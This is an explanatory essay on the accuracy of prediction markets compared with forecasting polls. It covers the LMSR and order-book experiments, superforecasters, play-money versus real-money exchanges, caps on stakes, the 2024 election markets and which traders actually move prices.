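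The rule works much like a scored survey, because each trader in effect states a probability and is scored on how much it improves on the previous one. A trader who moves the price from p to r earns 100 × b × log(r/p) if the event happens, which is a multiple of the improvement in the logarithmic score that Metaculus uses. If the event doesn't happen, the same formula applies to the probabilities of "no". In the example above, the buyer gains about $4,500 or loses about $5,500. Traders who care only about their expected winnings, and have enough money, do best by moving the price to the probability they believe.

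The operator covers the program's losses, which on a yes/no question that starts at $50 can be at most 100 × b × log 2, or about $17,300 when b is 250. A larger b makes the price steadier and trading easier, but it raises the maximum loss in proportion.

In the third season, the project randomly assigned 664 people to an order-book market and 679 to an LMSR market. Atanasov and colleagues report that over 147 questions the LMSR market scored 0.211 and the order-book market 0.245, a 14% reduction in error that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.024). The two markets attracted similar numbers of traders and orders, so greater activity doesn't explain the LMSR market's better score.

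The order-book market did worst on questions with fewer than about 100 traders. It also lagged the scored surveys most early in a question's life and had almost caught up by the end. Atanasov and colleagues looked for these patterns after the fact, and the link with the number of traders is weak (a correlation of 0.17), though Hanson's theory predicts it. In a laboratory study, *Prediction markets*, Healy and colleagues (2010) also found that an order-book market struggles when there are few traders and the information is complex. An iterated poll, in which people give estimates over several rounds, did better under those conditions.

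### The system or the people

The LMSR result changes how the 2017 experiment should be interpreted, because the polls in that experiment beat a kind of market that performs poorly with small crowds. For the fourth season, the project switched to LMSR markets and ran four groups on the same 136 questions. Two groups were superforecasters, with 122 trading in a market and 139 in a team poll. The other two were ordinary forecasters, with 404 in the market and 430 in the polls.

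| Brier score (0 to 2) | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| LMSR market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team poll with full formula | 0.203 | 0.156 |

Atanasov and colleagues estimate that using superforecasters cut the Brier score by 0.045, or 21%, and that using a poll instead of a market cut it by 0.015. The effect of using superforecasters was far too large to be chance, but the effect of using a poll was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The data are consistent with polls being better than markets by as much as 0.035 or worse by as much as 0.005, so this kind of play-money market is unlikely to be much more accurate than a well-run poll.

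Superforecasters did better because of their discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, which was 0.44 in their polls and 0.37 in the ordinary ones. They had almost no advantage in calibration. Skill, habits and practice help explain why some people discriminate so much better than others.

A good formula could not make up for a weaker crowd. A plain average of the superforecasters' latest forecasts scored 0.166 (lower is better), while the ordinary forecasters scored 0.203 with the full formula and 0.228 without it. The formula improved the score by 0.025 for ordinary forecasters but only 0.010 for superforecasters, whose forecasts needed less correction. When Atanasov and colleagues averaged the forecasts of just two of the ten superforecaster teams, the score was about 0.176, still much better than that of the 430 ordinary forecasters. Superforecasters answered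 more than 70% of the questions on average, so such a small crowd may not do as well if its members take part less.

The markets were less accurate partly because their prices were too close to 50%. Extremizing the superforecaster market's prices with an a of 1.32, the value that worked best on the previous season's LMSR prices, improved their score from 0.173 to 0.161 and removed most of the gap with the polls. Extremizing had not helped in the order-book market that Dana and colleagues studied.

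The LMSR formula may explain this caution. A trader who spent the entire $10,000 starting balance on "yes" in a new market would move the price only from $50 to about $66, so confident traders could run out of money before the price reached their own probability. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that a lower b might also have corrected the caution, though they could not test this afterwards.

The project did not assign superforecasters at random to the elite polls and the elite market. Those who had already been superforecasters in the third season chose between them, and 85 of the 107 stayed with the polls. Most new superforecasters stayed with the system they had come from. Returning superforecasters had been more accurate than new ones in the third season, so the polls probably had the stronger group. This would make the polls look better than they are, which strengthens the case that markets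 can match them. The elite poll participants also worked in teams while the traders worked alone, so the experiment can't separate the effect of stating probabilities from the effect of talking to teammates.

Markets and polls identified elite forecasters equally well. Traders who reached the top 2% by earnings were as accurate in the next season's polls as people who had qualified through polls. Among ordinary forecasters, polls gave more consistent rankings. The correlation between a forecaster's rank in one season and the next was 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets, where one large bet can greatly raise or lower a trader's rank. Organisers therefore have a reason to prefer polls if they want to identify good forecasters as well as predict events.

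In *Elite-Only Financial Markets*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts these findings but doubts that public institutions should act on them. He thinks a manager who can ask more than a thousand people about 150 questions over several years, and who trusts somebody to pick the best forecasters, may well do better with a small elite. But if a market's prices guided laws or public policy, whoever decided who counted as elite would come under pressure to favour certain groups, so Hanson would let as many people trade as possible. A reader commented on the post that Mellers and Tetlock, two of the study's authors, founded Good Judgment and so have a commercial interest in the finding that selecting people matters more than the system they use.

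### The play-money objection

All the project's markets used play money and had hundreds of traders. Atanasov wrote in Scientific American that nobody knew whether strong cash incentives and a much larger crowd would put markets ahead. *Against prediction markets* quotes a passage from *Superforecasting* in which Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner concede that critics "may be right" that the superforecaster teams beat the markets only because the markets lacked real money and a critical mass of traders.

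Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi also argue, in *How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives?*, that the team members may have been more motivated than the traders, because the project put great effort into its forecasting teams and even organised meetings for them. Strijbis and colleagues ran their own LMSR market on geopolitical events in 2023 and 2024. Each participant received €10 to trade with in each of three rounds and kept the final balance. The best trader made €198 in one round, and nobody could lose their own money.

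One study compared a prediction market with polls from Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, a public site run by Good Judgment, on two dozen similar questions. The market scored 0.046 and the polls 0.073, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better. The gap may not be due to the market itself, because the participants were different people and some of the questions had different wording or closing dates.

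The result also depends heavily on a single election. Six of the 24 forecasts concern Argentina's 2023 presidential race, including separate entries for rival candidates. Before the runoff, the market gave the eventual winner, Javier Milei, a 45% chance, and Good Judgment Open gave him 23%. Those six forecasts account for about nine-tenths of the market's advantage. On the other 18, the market scored about 0.018 and the polls about 0.022. Most of these were about unlikely events, such as Russia using a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, and both methods correctly gave them low probabilities.

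## Does staking real money make forecasts better?

Critics of the Good Judgment Project's experiments suspect that its markets would have beaten the polls if traders had been risking their own money. *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers, Pennock and colleagues, 2004) sets out the case for and against the idea that real money improves forecasts, then tests it. Real money gives traders a reason to do research. Someone who spends a weekend reading court filings and learns that a contract trading at 40 cents is worth 60 can expect to earn 50% on whatever they stake. Money also lets traders bet more when they are confident.

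One argument for play money is that leaderboards, bragging rights and small prizes also give people a reason to do research, and traders can still stake more points when they feel confident. Play money may even give more influence to better forecasters. In a real-money market, influence depends partly on wealth, which people can inherit or earn through skills unrelated to forecasting. On a play-money site, the only way to build up a large balance is to forecast well. By 2003 the most successful traders on one such site, NewsFutures, had up to 20,000 times the starting allowance.

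Play money has its own weakness. Its prizes usually go to the top few traders, so someone in the middle of the rankings loses nothing by betting everything on a long shot.

### Football, films and the Dow

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared NewsFutures, a play-money exchange, with TradeSports, a real-money exchange, on the same 208 American football games in the autumn of 2003. They used the last price on each site before noon on game day. The Brier scores were almost identical, at about 0.218 for play money and 0.219 for real money. They also entered both sets of prices in an online contest in which 1,947 people gave probabilities for the same games. After fourteen weeks, the play-money market ranked 11th and the real-money market 12th.

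The two sites' prices were only 3.4 percentage points apart on average, so neither could be much more accurate than the other. Football is also a weak test of whether real money helps, because play-money traders can look up bookmakers' odds and benefit from research done by people with real money at stake. Servan-Schreiber, who was chief executive of NewsFutures, the play-money site, and his colleagues think the prices differed too much for both sites to have simply copied the odds. Each site's prices also seemed to reflect information that the other's lacked. Buying a team on whichever site priced it lower would have made a profit on both sites, before trading costs, so the best forecast lay somewhere between the two prices.

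According to Gruca, Berg and Cipriano's *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets*, Rosenbloom and Notz (2005) found that real-money markets were significantly better than play-money markets at predicting whether the Dow Jones share index would rise or fall that day. Real-money markets were also more accurate on a small set of other events that included tennis, golf and politics, but there was no difference for baseball, basketball and hockey. Rosenbloom and Notz suggest that when there are no published odds to consult, the best-informed traders choose real-money markets because they can profit from what they know. They also suggest that losing traders in a real-money market eventually run out of money and leave, while those in a play-money market stay and keep distorting the price.

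Gruca and colleagues compared real-money and play-money forecasts of the four-week box office takings of 19 films, for which no bookmaker published odds. The real-money forecasts came from the Iowa market and the play-money forecasts from the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a game with more than 1.5 million registered players. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. If anything, play money did better, with an average error of about 31% against 41% for Iowa, calculated from the figures they list for each film. But the real-money stakes were small. In nine of the Iowa markets, every trader was a business student who had received $5 or $10 to trade with and had to make at least two trades for a course.

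Gruca and colleagues looked at more than 500 films on the Hollywood exchange from 1999 to 2002. If play money steadily moves influence to good forecasters, accuracy should have improved over those years, but it did not improve significantly. They think a stream of new and less knowledgeable players may have offset any gain.

### Twelve years of play money

A more recent comparison comes from Hypermind, which has run play-money markets since 2014, mostly on elections, geopolitics and economics. Traders all start with the same amount and get no refills, so poor forecasters lose influence, which answers the second of Rosenbloom and Notz's objections. The best traders share a few thousand euros a year. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, analyzed all 1,141 markets that had resolved cleanly by July 2026. Prizes for those markets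 totaled €72,000, or about €63 per market, while traders exchanged about $3.6 billion on Polymarket's 2024 presidential market alone.

Hypermind's prices had a Brier score of 0.119 halfway through each market's life. For the two real-money exchanges, Servan-Schreiber used scores from Brier.fyi, an independent project that had selected 259 Polymarket markets and 183 Kalshi markets with close counterparts on other platforms. Polymarket scored 0.165 and Kalshi 0.199. Both did worst on sports, which Hypermind hardly covers, so Servan-Schreiber recalculated their scores to match Hypermind's mix of subjects.

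| Subject | Share of Hypermind's markets | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections and geopolitics | 70% | 0.163 | 0.161 |
| Economy | 21% | 0.125 | 0.073 |
| Science, technology and health | 4% | 0.103 | 0.192 |
| Sports | 3% | 0.252 | 0.336 |
| Other | 2% | 0.173 | 0.300 |
| Average with Hypermind's mix | | 0.155 | 0.151 |

The adjustment relies on small samples. Only about 13 Kalshi markets concerned the economy, but they determine a fifth of Kalshi's adjusted score. If they had scored the same as Polymarket's economic markets, Kalshi's adjusted score would have been about 0.16. The adjustment also can't correct for differences within a subject. For example, one platform may ask about close elections and another about safe ones. The platforms' questions also came from different years and were worded differently.

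Timing probably hurt Hypermind's score, because many of its markets stay open for months or years and the halfway point is often long before the outcome. Splitting a question with many candidates into separate yes/no forecasts usually improves a Brier score, and about two-fifths of Hypermind's markets had three or more outcomes. But this doesn't seem to explain much of Hypermind's lead, since its two-outcome markets alone scored about 0.125 when averaged over every day they were open.

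Servan-Schreiber, whose company had an interest in the result, claims only that Hypermind is about as accurate as the other two platforms, and says that a conclusive test would need to compare forecasts on identical questions at the same moments. That seems fair, since the data can't rank the three platforms but would probably have shown a large loss of accuracy from using play money on political questions.

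All three platforms were also well calibrated, with average gaps between prices and how often the events happened of 1.8 percentage points for Hypermind, 2.0 for Polymarket and 1.6 for Kalshi. Kalshi's figure mostly reflects contracts priced near 50%, because 88% of its 347,373 contracts traded between 45% and 50% at their halfway point. Many of these were short-term bets that were close to coin flips.

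### What a cap on stakes does

Real-money markets also differ in how much each person can stake. In 2024 PredictIt, a research-oriented exchange, capped each trader at $850 per contract under its arrangement with the US regulator, while the largest traders on Polymarket staked millions.

A cap on stakes weakens the main argument for using real money, because it stops a well-informed trader from betting enough to correct a wrong price. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) uses a simplified model in which the price is the average of traders' beliefs, weighted by how much money each trader stakes. Suppose 100 casual traders stake $100 each and think an event has a 40% chance, while five well-informed traders think it has a 60% chance. If the five stake $20,000 each, they supply $100,000 of the $110,000 staked, and the price is about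 58%. If a cap limits them to $850 each, they supply only $4,250 of $14,250, and the price is about 46%.

The economist David Rothschild made the same point about PredictIt after the 2022 midterms, in a reply published in *How good are election prediction markets?* (2022). He wrote that a very confident person could not "swoop in and correct" a biased market, so some prices reflected the average trader more than the most confident one. But a cap also limits the influence of large traders who are confident and wrong. If the true chance in the example were 40%, the capped market would be more accurate.

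Caps and fees can also leave obvious errors in place. Crane and Strumpf describe a study by Crane and Vinson (2023) that tested whether a trader could have made money on PredictIt during the 2020 election by following FiveThirtyEight's poll-based forecasts. The trader would have profited only on contracts that were almost certain to pay out, because PredictIt's rules kept their prices below $1. At 95 cents, a trader who spent the $850 limit would get about 895 contracts and gain about $45 before fees, so few people had much reason to push the price higher. In contests where the result was in doubt, PredictIt was more accurate than FiveThirtyEight's model.

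### Two rankings of the 2024 markets

PredictIt capped traders' stakes during the 2024 election, while Kalshi and Polymarket had no comparable cap. Two studies of that election ranked the three exchanges' accuracy in opposite orders.

Clinton and Huang's *Prediction Markets?* (2025) examined more than 2,500 political markets during the last five weeks of the campaign. Prices predicted the outcome better than chance in 93% of PredictIt's markets, 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's. Crane and Strumpf, using data that Kalshi and PredictIt helped to provide, averaged daily Brier scores for the presidential race from 7 October to 5 November. Polymarket scored 0.166, Kalshi 0.185 and PredictIt 0.219 (lower is better).

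The two studies cover almost the same weeks, so timing explains little of the conflict, but they measured accuracy differently. Clinton and Huang counted the markets that favored the correct outcome. All three exchanges gave Trump more than a 50% chance on average over the month, so each got the presidential race right by that standard. Polymarket has a better Brier score than the other two because it was more confident in the winner.

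The Brier ranking of the three exchanges comes from a single contest, whereas Clinton and Huang included markets ranging from the presidency to the exact winning margin or whether a candidate would say a particular word. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) reports that these niche markets were the least accurate and were most common on Polymarket. When Clinton and Huang took the type of market into account, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly in accuracy, but PredictIt was still ahead of both.

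PredictIt's remaining lead is only weak evidence for caps on stakes, because exchanges also choose which contests to list within each type, and a market on a safe seat is much easier to get right than one on a close race. DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* reports that Clinton and Huang blame Polymarket's poor result on its nearly unlimited stakes, which they say attract large speculators and let one person move the price. Comparing three exchanges in one election can't separate that effect from the exchanges' other differences. In the same article, a Kalshi spokesman dismissed the study, arguing that calibration is the true measure of accuracy. But a well-calibrated market may still be bad at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

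Crane and Strumpf's ranking has a different problem. It depends on one result. Trump's price over the month averaged 59.5% on Polymarket, 2.4 points less on Kalshi, and about 53% on PredictIt. The table shows roughly what each average price would have scored under either result.

| Forecast | Average chance for Trump | Score, as Trump won | Score if Harris had won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 59.5% | 0.16 | 0.35 |
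| Kalshi | 57.1% | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| PredictIt | 53% | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Always 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If Harris had won, the ranking would have been exactly reversed, with the poll-based models, which were at 50% to 51%, ahead of every market. A forecast's expected Brier score depends on how close it is to the event's true probability, so Polymarket's price was a better forecast than PredictIt's only if Trump's true chance was above about 56%, the midpoint between the two prices. Nobody can tell from one election whether it was, even with thirty daily scores, because they all depend on the same result.

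Crane and Strumpf's second test has the same weakness. They imagined a trader who believed a model's forecast and bought one Kalshi contract a day based on it. A trader who believed FiveThirtyEight would have lost 92 cents of every dollar staked on the national race, because the model usually led them to buy Harris. If Harris had won, each Harris contract, bought at about 43 cents, would have paid $1, and the trader would have more than doubled their money.

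The gaps between the markets are much smaller in races other than Trump's own. PredictIt listed only two of the Senate races that Crane and Strumpf studied, in Arizona and Ohio, and scored 0.119 on them against Kalshi's 0.117 (lower is better). The Democrat won in Arizona and the Republican in Ohio, so a lean toward one party couldn't have helped in both. Polymarket scored better than Kalshi in the seven battleground states, all of which Trump won, but the two tied at 0.090 over nineteen Senate races, and Kalshi did better over nine races for governor, with 0.100 against 0.108.

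PredictIt's prices may also have been accurate partly because its traders could see prices on uncapped exchanges. Aktuğ and Torul (2026), in *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets*, estimated how much of the movement in the shared underlying price began on each of nine betting platforms in 2024. Polymarket and Betfair, a British betting exchange, together accounted for nearly 85%. Clinton and Huang, however, found that changes in daily closing prices were largely unrelated across exchanges, which suggests that traders weren't copying prices. Both findings could be true if prices stayed within a few points of each other and most of the daily movement was noise. It is therefore unclear how accurate a capped market would be on its own.

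### Does money work through volume?

If money improves forecasts by drawing in more trading, markets with more money in them should be more accurate. Crane and Strumpf's results for Kalshi and FiveThirtyEight seem to fit that prediction.

| Contests in 2024 | Money staked on Kalshi | Kalshi | FiveThirtyEight | Kalshi's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National presidential race | $168 million | 0.185 | 0.252 | 0.067 |
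| Presidential race, 56 states and districts | $48 million | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.012 |
| 19 Senate races | $10 million | 0.090 | 0.094 | 0.004 |
| Control of the House | $424,000 | 0.264 | 0.233 | −0.031 |
| 24 House districts | $236,000 | 0.241 | 0.192 | −0.049 |

In the House districts, Kalshi did only slightly better than a forecast of 50% for every race, which has a Brier score of 0.25. FiveThirtyEight's model was more accurate than Kalshi in 20 of the 24 races. Crane and Strumpf conclude that low trading volume weakened traders' incentives and made these markets less accurate.

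But the order of the table has another explanation. Kalshi's biggest advantages came in the presidential contests, where it gave Trump, who won, a higher chance than the model did. Trump was not on the ballot in the congressional races, and there Kalshi was about as accurate as the model for the Senate and less accurate for the House.

The House results are limited. Kalshi opened the district contracts only six days before the election, and the 24 races partly followed the same national mood, so they amount to far fewer than 24 independent tests. Judging by their scores, the market and the model were only about three percentage points apart on the single contract for control of the House. Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of a thin market from that of a bad week.

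In Clinton and Huang's larger sample, markets with more trading were no more accurate once the researchers allowed for the type of event, according to Good Authority. One possible reason, given in *Building the truth machine*, an online essay on political prediction markets, is that some markets attract little trading because the price is already right, so nobody can gain by changing it. The essay also says that the gap between the best bid and the best offer on political contracts typically exceeds 20% of the midpoint price.

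The 2003 football experiment suggests that a small amount of money can be enough. TradeSports contracts averaged $7,530 in trades each, close to the roughly $9,800 per House district on Kalshi, and TradeSports outperformed about 99% of the people in the forecasting contest. Small sums may have been enough because football fans study the teams for pleasure and anyone could consult bookmakers' odds.

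Good information on the House races was public too, in FiveThirtyEight's district forecasts. A trader who followed them would have earned 58 cents on each dollar staked at Kalshi's prices, before fees, but too few people did so to correct those prices. Each market had so little money in it that a heavy bet would have moved the price and used up most of the profit, and a wide gap between bids and offers would have taken more. Larger stakes may therefore matter most on obscure questions, where few people would look up even a free forecast unless they could make money from it.

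## Who has to be in the crowd?

In the 2024 House races, too few people traded on a free public forecast to correct Kalshi's prices. A thousand more traders might have corrected them, but so might one person who had read the forecast and had enough money. Researchers disagree about whether a large crowd or a few informed, well-funded traders work better.

Atanasov and colleagues describe two positions. The first, popularised by James Surowiecki's book *The Wisdom of Crowds*, is that a crowd does well because it is large, varied and egalitarian, and that the skill of each member matters less. Woolley and colleagues (2010) found that a group's collective intelligence had more to do with how equally its members contributed than with their IQ scores. The second position is that accurate crowds consist of accurate people, so an organiser should find the best forecasters and rely on them. Two studies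 from 2014, by Mannes and colleagues and by Goldstein and colleagues, found that small groups with strong records tend to beat larger, less selective crowds in prediction polls.

The argument for variety is about what people know, not their age or sex. Ten men in their thirties who each follow a different country may together know more than a representative sample of the public who have all read the same newspaper. Crane and Strumpf note that Surowiecki, too, meant variety of perspectives and information. Critics of election markets, however, often mean that traders should resemble voters.

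### How a few traders can set a price

Suppose 50 supporters of a candidate each think she has a 70% chance of winning, and one other person thinks she has a 50% chance. In a prediction poll, the average of the 51 forecasts is 69.6%, so the dissenter barely changes it.

In a market, one dissenter with enough money can outweigh everyone else combined. If the supporters, who believe 70%, stake $20 each on a contract that pays $1, they have $1,000 in total. The dissenter thinks the contract is worth 50 cents, so selling it at 55 cents looks profitable. At that price the supporters can buy about 1,800 contracts, and the dissenter can supply them all by putting up 45 cents for each, or about $820. This holds the price at 55 cents even though almost everyone in the market believes 70%. A second trader who also believed 50% would offer contracts at 54 cents to win the business, and competition would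 push the price closer to 50 cents.

Forsythe and colleagues (1992) proposed the marginal trader hypothesis to explain why the Iowa market forecast well in 1988, when only members of the University of Iowa could trade. The typical trader had ordinary biases, but they argued that a small group of active, unbiased traders set the price.

The hypothesis needs informed people who have money and want to bet it, and they don't always turn up. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) found that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals, and it argues that a bias can survive when few informed traders bet against it. Strangers may know or care too little about somebody's marathon training to bet against an overestimate.

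### Whose politics were in the 2024 price?

In autumn 2024, election markets put Donald Trump's chance of winning 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the leading poll-based models did. Many critics blamed the traders, who were mostly young men. Nate Silver, then a paid adviser to Polymarket, wrote that its users had become more "Trump-leaning".

Crane and Strumpf argue that an unrepresentative crowd biases the price only if traders' estimates also depend on their own identity. The bias is roughly the crowd's difference from the population multiplied by the effect of identity on estimates. If a market's money comes from places 20 points more Democratic than the country, and each point raises a trader's estimate of the Democrat's chance by half a point, the Democrat's price will be 10 points too high. If traders are willing to bet against the candidate they hope will win, the effect of identity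 is zero and so is the bias.

To test this, they used anonymous records of Kalshi's election trading from 4 October to 5 November 2024. Kalshi, which has a commercial interest in the answer, supplied the data. Men made up 86% of the traders and placed 97% of the money. Half the traders were under 30. Weighted by money, the areas where traders lived voted only 28% Republican on average, yet 60% of the money backed Republican positions.

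Those last two figures are weaker evidence than they seem that traders widely bet against their neighbors' politics. About 0.2% of users, or roughly 400 accounts, generated 79% of the trading volume, so the 28% mainly describes the neighborhoods of a few hundred heavy traders, many of them in big cities. The 60% partly reflects the price of the contracts. When someone buys a new Trump contract at 60 cents, someone else pays 40 cents for the opposite side, so 60% of the money is bet on Trump regardless of the traders' preferences. Trump's price on Kalshi averaged about 57 cents in the last month.

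Comparing groups of traders with one another avoids this problem.

| Trades per person | Share of traders | Share of all volume | Money on Trump's side | Profit per $100 traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | 27% | −$55.90 |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | 56% | −$9.60 |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | 59% | −$9.50 |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | 68% | −$1.60 |
| Over 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | 64% | +$1.50 |

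*Kalshi's election traders in 2024, from Crane and Strumpf. "Trump's side" covers the two main presidential contracts.*

People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Harris. Some may have been backing the candidate they supported, while others may have liked the cheaper contract, since casual bettors have historically overpaid for long shots. The data fit the second explanation at least as well, because single-trade users favored Harris in Republican areas too.

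Among people with ten trades or fewer, those from an area 10 points more Republican put about 5 points more of their money on Republicans. The difference was 3 points for people with 11 to 100 trades and 0.8 points for those with more than 100, which could easily be chance. Men voted for Trump by 55 to 43, but among people with ten trades or fewer, they put a smaller share of their money on Republicans than women did, which was also contrary to what the critics assumed.

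The lack of partisanship among heavy traders is unsurprising, because most of their volume came from people who held both sides of the same contract. These people earn money from the gap between buying and selling prices, so their positions don't reveal an opinion. Heavy traders who mostly took one side still showed some partisanship. The share of their money that they put on Republicans was 20 percentage points higher in strongly Republican areas than in strongly Democratic ones. Among casual one-sided traders, the gap was over 30 points.

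Crane and Strumpf also rely on heavy traders accounting for 93% of the volume, but volume counts the same money each time someone buys and sells again. People with 100 trades or fewer supplied about 45% of the money spent buying the two main presidential contracts, so their habits could have influenced the price more than the 93% implies. But when Crane and Strumpf pooled all traders and weighted them by money, the estimated gap between Republicans and Democrats was only 0.6 points, so there was little partisanship to distort the price.

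The study can't show who first worked out the price. Kalshi's prices closely followed those on Polymarket and at British bookmakers, and Crane and Strumpf had no comparable records of the people trading there.

### Bettors in 2016 and 1900

Traders' politics showed more clearly in their bets on PredictIt, which capped stakes. Crane and Strumpf obtained records of 962 people who traded there on the 2016 contest between Trump and Hillary Clinton. Registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump, and registered Democrats put 36% on him.

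This fits the theory that a cap lets more of the traders' politics into the price, but the comparison with Kalshi is loose because party registration reveals a person's politics more precisely than the vote in their zip code. Only 239 of the traders had registered with a major party, and they bought little more than a fifth of the shares. Politics didn't fully determine even committed partisans' trades, and donors to Clinton's campaign bought more Trump shares than otherwise similar traders. Crane and Strumpf interpret this as insurance, since the shares would pay the donors some money if Clinton lost.

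For an older example, they found 80 people whom New York newspapers had named as bettors on the 1900 presidential election and looked them up in that year's census. All 80 were men, and 44% were bankers or brokers, compared with 0.6% of the city's men. Their median age was 41, compared with 22 for all males in the city, including children. The favorite in the New York markets won every presidential election from 1884 to 1940 except one.

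The 1900 sample covers people prominent enough to get into the papers and doesn't record whether they bet with or against their own politics. William McKinley also won that election easily, so the markets' longer record is better evidence that a narrow group can forecast a national vote, though it can't show whether a broader group would have done better.

### The informed minority on Polymarket

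A stronger test is to identify the traders whose orders move prices toward the right answer. Gomez-Cram, in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, summarizes a 2026 working paper, written with three colleagues, that does this for trading on Polymarket from 2023 to 2025. According to The Jerusalem Post, the study covers 1.72 million accounts, 98,906 events and $13.76 billion in trades.

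Profit alone is a poor sign of skill, because someone can make a fortune on one lucky bet. *Wisdom of a Few?* (LeCompte, 2026) therefore compared each account's record with 10,000 simulated records in which chance decided the result. It found that 3.1% of accounts had gains too large to put down to luck. Another 0.1% were market makers, who post standing offers to buy and sell. Together these two groups took more than 30% of the profits.

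Their orders predicted both the next change in price and the final outcome, and prices were closer to the outcome when those orders made up more of the trading. The other accounts generated most of the volume, but Gomez-Cram reports that they didn't improve accuracy.

The researchers then tested the skilled accounts again on a separate set of data. The Jerusalem Post reports that 44% were still rated skilled, compared with about 10% in a similar test of mutual funds. By luck alone, roughly 3% would have earned the label again. More than half lost it, so the group with lasting skill is probably smaller than 3% of accounts. Big winners were often just lucky. Only 12% of the accounts with the largest profits beat the simulations, and about 60% of the lucky winners lost money on a separate set of events.

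Joshua Della Vedova's study of 222 million trades, summarized in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, found that automated traders profited because they bought at better prices, not because they picked winners more often. Casual traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while automated traders picked it 49.9% of the time and made $133 million. Someone who is right 55% of the time makes a 10% return buying at 50 cents, but would have to be right 85% of the time to break even at 85 cents. Casual traders typically bought about three days before the outcome, when the price already reflected much of the news, while automated traders bought more than eight days before. Roughly 70% of the automated traders' advantage came from this timing, and the rest came from posting offers and waiting for others to accept them.

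This finding fits part of the Polymarket study, since market makers also profit from patience and good prices. It is harder to reconcile with the 3.1% of accounts that seemed well informed. Della Vedova found that no type of trader was right more often than the prices implied. But he compared broad types, such as bots and casual traders, and the average for a large group could hide a few well-informed accounts. The traders who earn money are also not necessarily the ones who correct the price. A newspaper reader who buys at 85 cents may be right but earn little, because somebody better informed has already pushed the price up from 50.

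*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) casts some doubt on lasting skill. Across 588 million Polymarket trades, the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the gains. Users who had a good month were only modestly more likely to have another the next month, and this could reflect which accounts stay in the data instead of skill, for example because people who lose early may stop trading. Akey and colleagues measured month-to-month results, whereas the 44% refers only to accounts that had already passed the test against chance, so both findings could be right.

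*Prediction Laundering* (2026) treats this concentration as a defect because the price then reflects the strategic moves of a few dominant traders instead of a shared belief. That is a fair objection to calling the price "what the public thinks", but it isn't evidence that the price is wrong. The Polymarket study found that prices were more accurate when the informed minority was more active.

### Why the losers matter

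The 3% of accounts that correct prices need less-informed traders to bet against, because they can't make money trading only with people who know as much as they do. *Prediction markets and the need for “dumb money”* (2024), a blog post, argues that "smart money" corrects prices because it can profit from people who bet for fun, and that a market can fail without them. Gomez-Cram says that on Polymarket, the majority's losses fund the informed minority.

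*Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) shows how this works on Kalshi, using 41.6 million trades. Market makers lose money when they trade with better-informed people. They could protect themselves by leaving a wide gap between their buying and selling prices, but that would discourage everyone else from trading. Kalshi's market makers widened the gap only modestly, because casual traders bought too many "yes" contracts in markets that mostly resolved "no". Profits from those trades covered the market makers' losses to better-informed people.

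*The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* points out that casual traders can also push prices away from the truth, so a small market without them might be more accurate. But without casual traders, there would be less reward for gathering information. Extra bettors help when they give informed people a reason to trade, and hurt when nobody has enough money or interest to correct them. This qualifies the usual view, stated in Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026), that more bettors make markets more accurate.

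Prediction polls, unlike markets, don't need participants who lose money. But if someone with no information enters 70% for an event that has a 20% chance, no other participant can profit by correcting the error. It goes into the average unless the organiser gives that person less weight or leaves them out, so choosing participants matters more than it does in a market.

### What makes superforecasters accurate

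Each season the Good Judgment Project selected its top 2% of forecasters as "superforecasters", and some of them had only been lucky. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner write in *Superforecasting* that about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top group from one year to the next, compared with the roughly 2% expected from luck alone. Atanasov and colleagues list traits that tend to go with accuracy, including fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), thinking style, and effort. A good record is the most direct evidence of skill, but it takes many questions to build one.

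The project also gave randomly chosen volunteers about an hour of training. Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock (2016) report in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* that this improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. Among other things, the volunteers learned to start with how often similar events had happened. For the question about the Second Thomas Shoal, a forecaster might ask how often a country has seized a reef that another country's troops occupied, then adjust for the latest news. Without that starting point, an alarming report about Chinese ships could easily lead someone to put the probability at 40%.

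Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, shared information and received a team score as well as their own. The project put only people it had already selected on these teams, so their later results reflect both their own skill and the help of skilled teammates. A reanalysis of the project's data also disputes how much teams and training improved ordinary forecasters.

Superforecasters kept their forecasts up to date, which matters a lot when organisers score every day that a question is open. Suppose two people give an event a 20% chance, and news a week later lowers it to 5%. One updates that day, and the other never returns to the question. If the question closes after 90 days and the event doesn't happen, the first averages a Brier score of about 0.005 and the second 0.04.

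In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers (2021) built a statistical model to find out which kinds of error these methods reduce. Bias is a consistent error in one direction, such as giving 30% to events that happen 20% of the time. Noise is variation unrelated to the event, such as giving different answers depending on mood. Information is whatever makes forecasts higher for events that happen than for events that don't.

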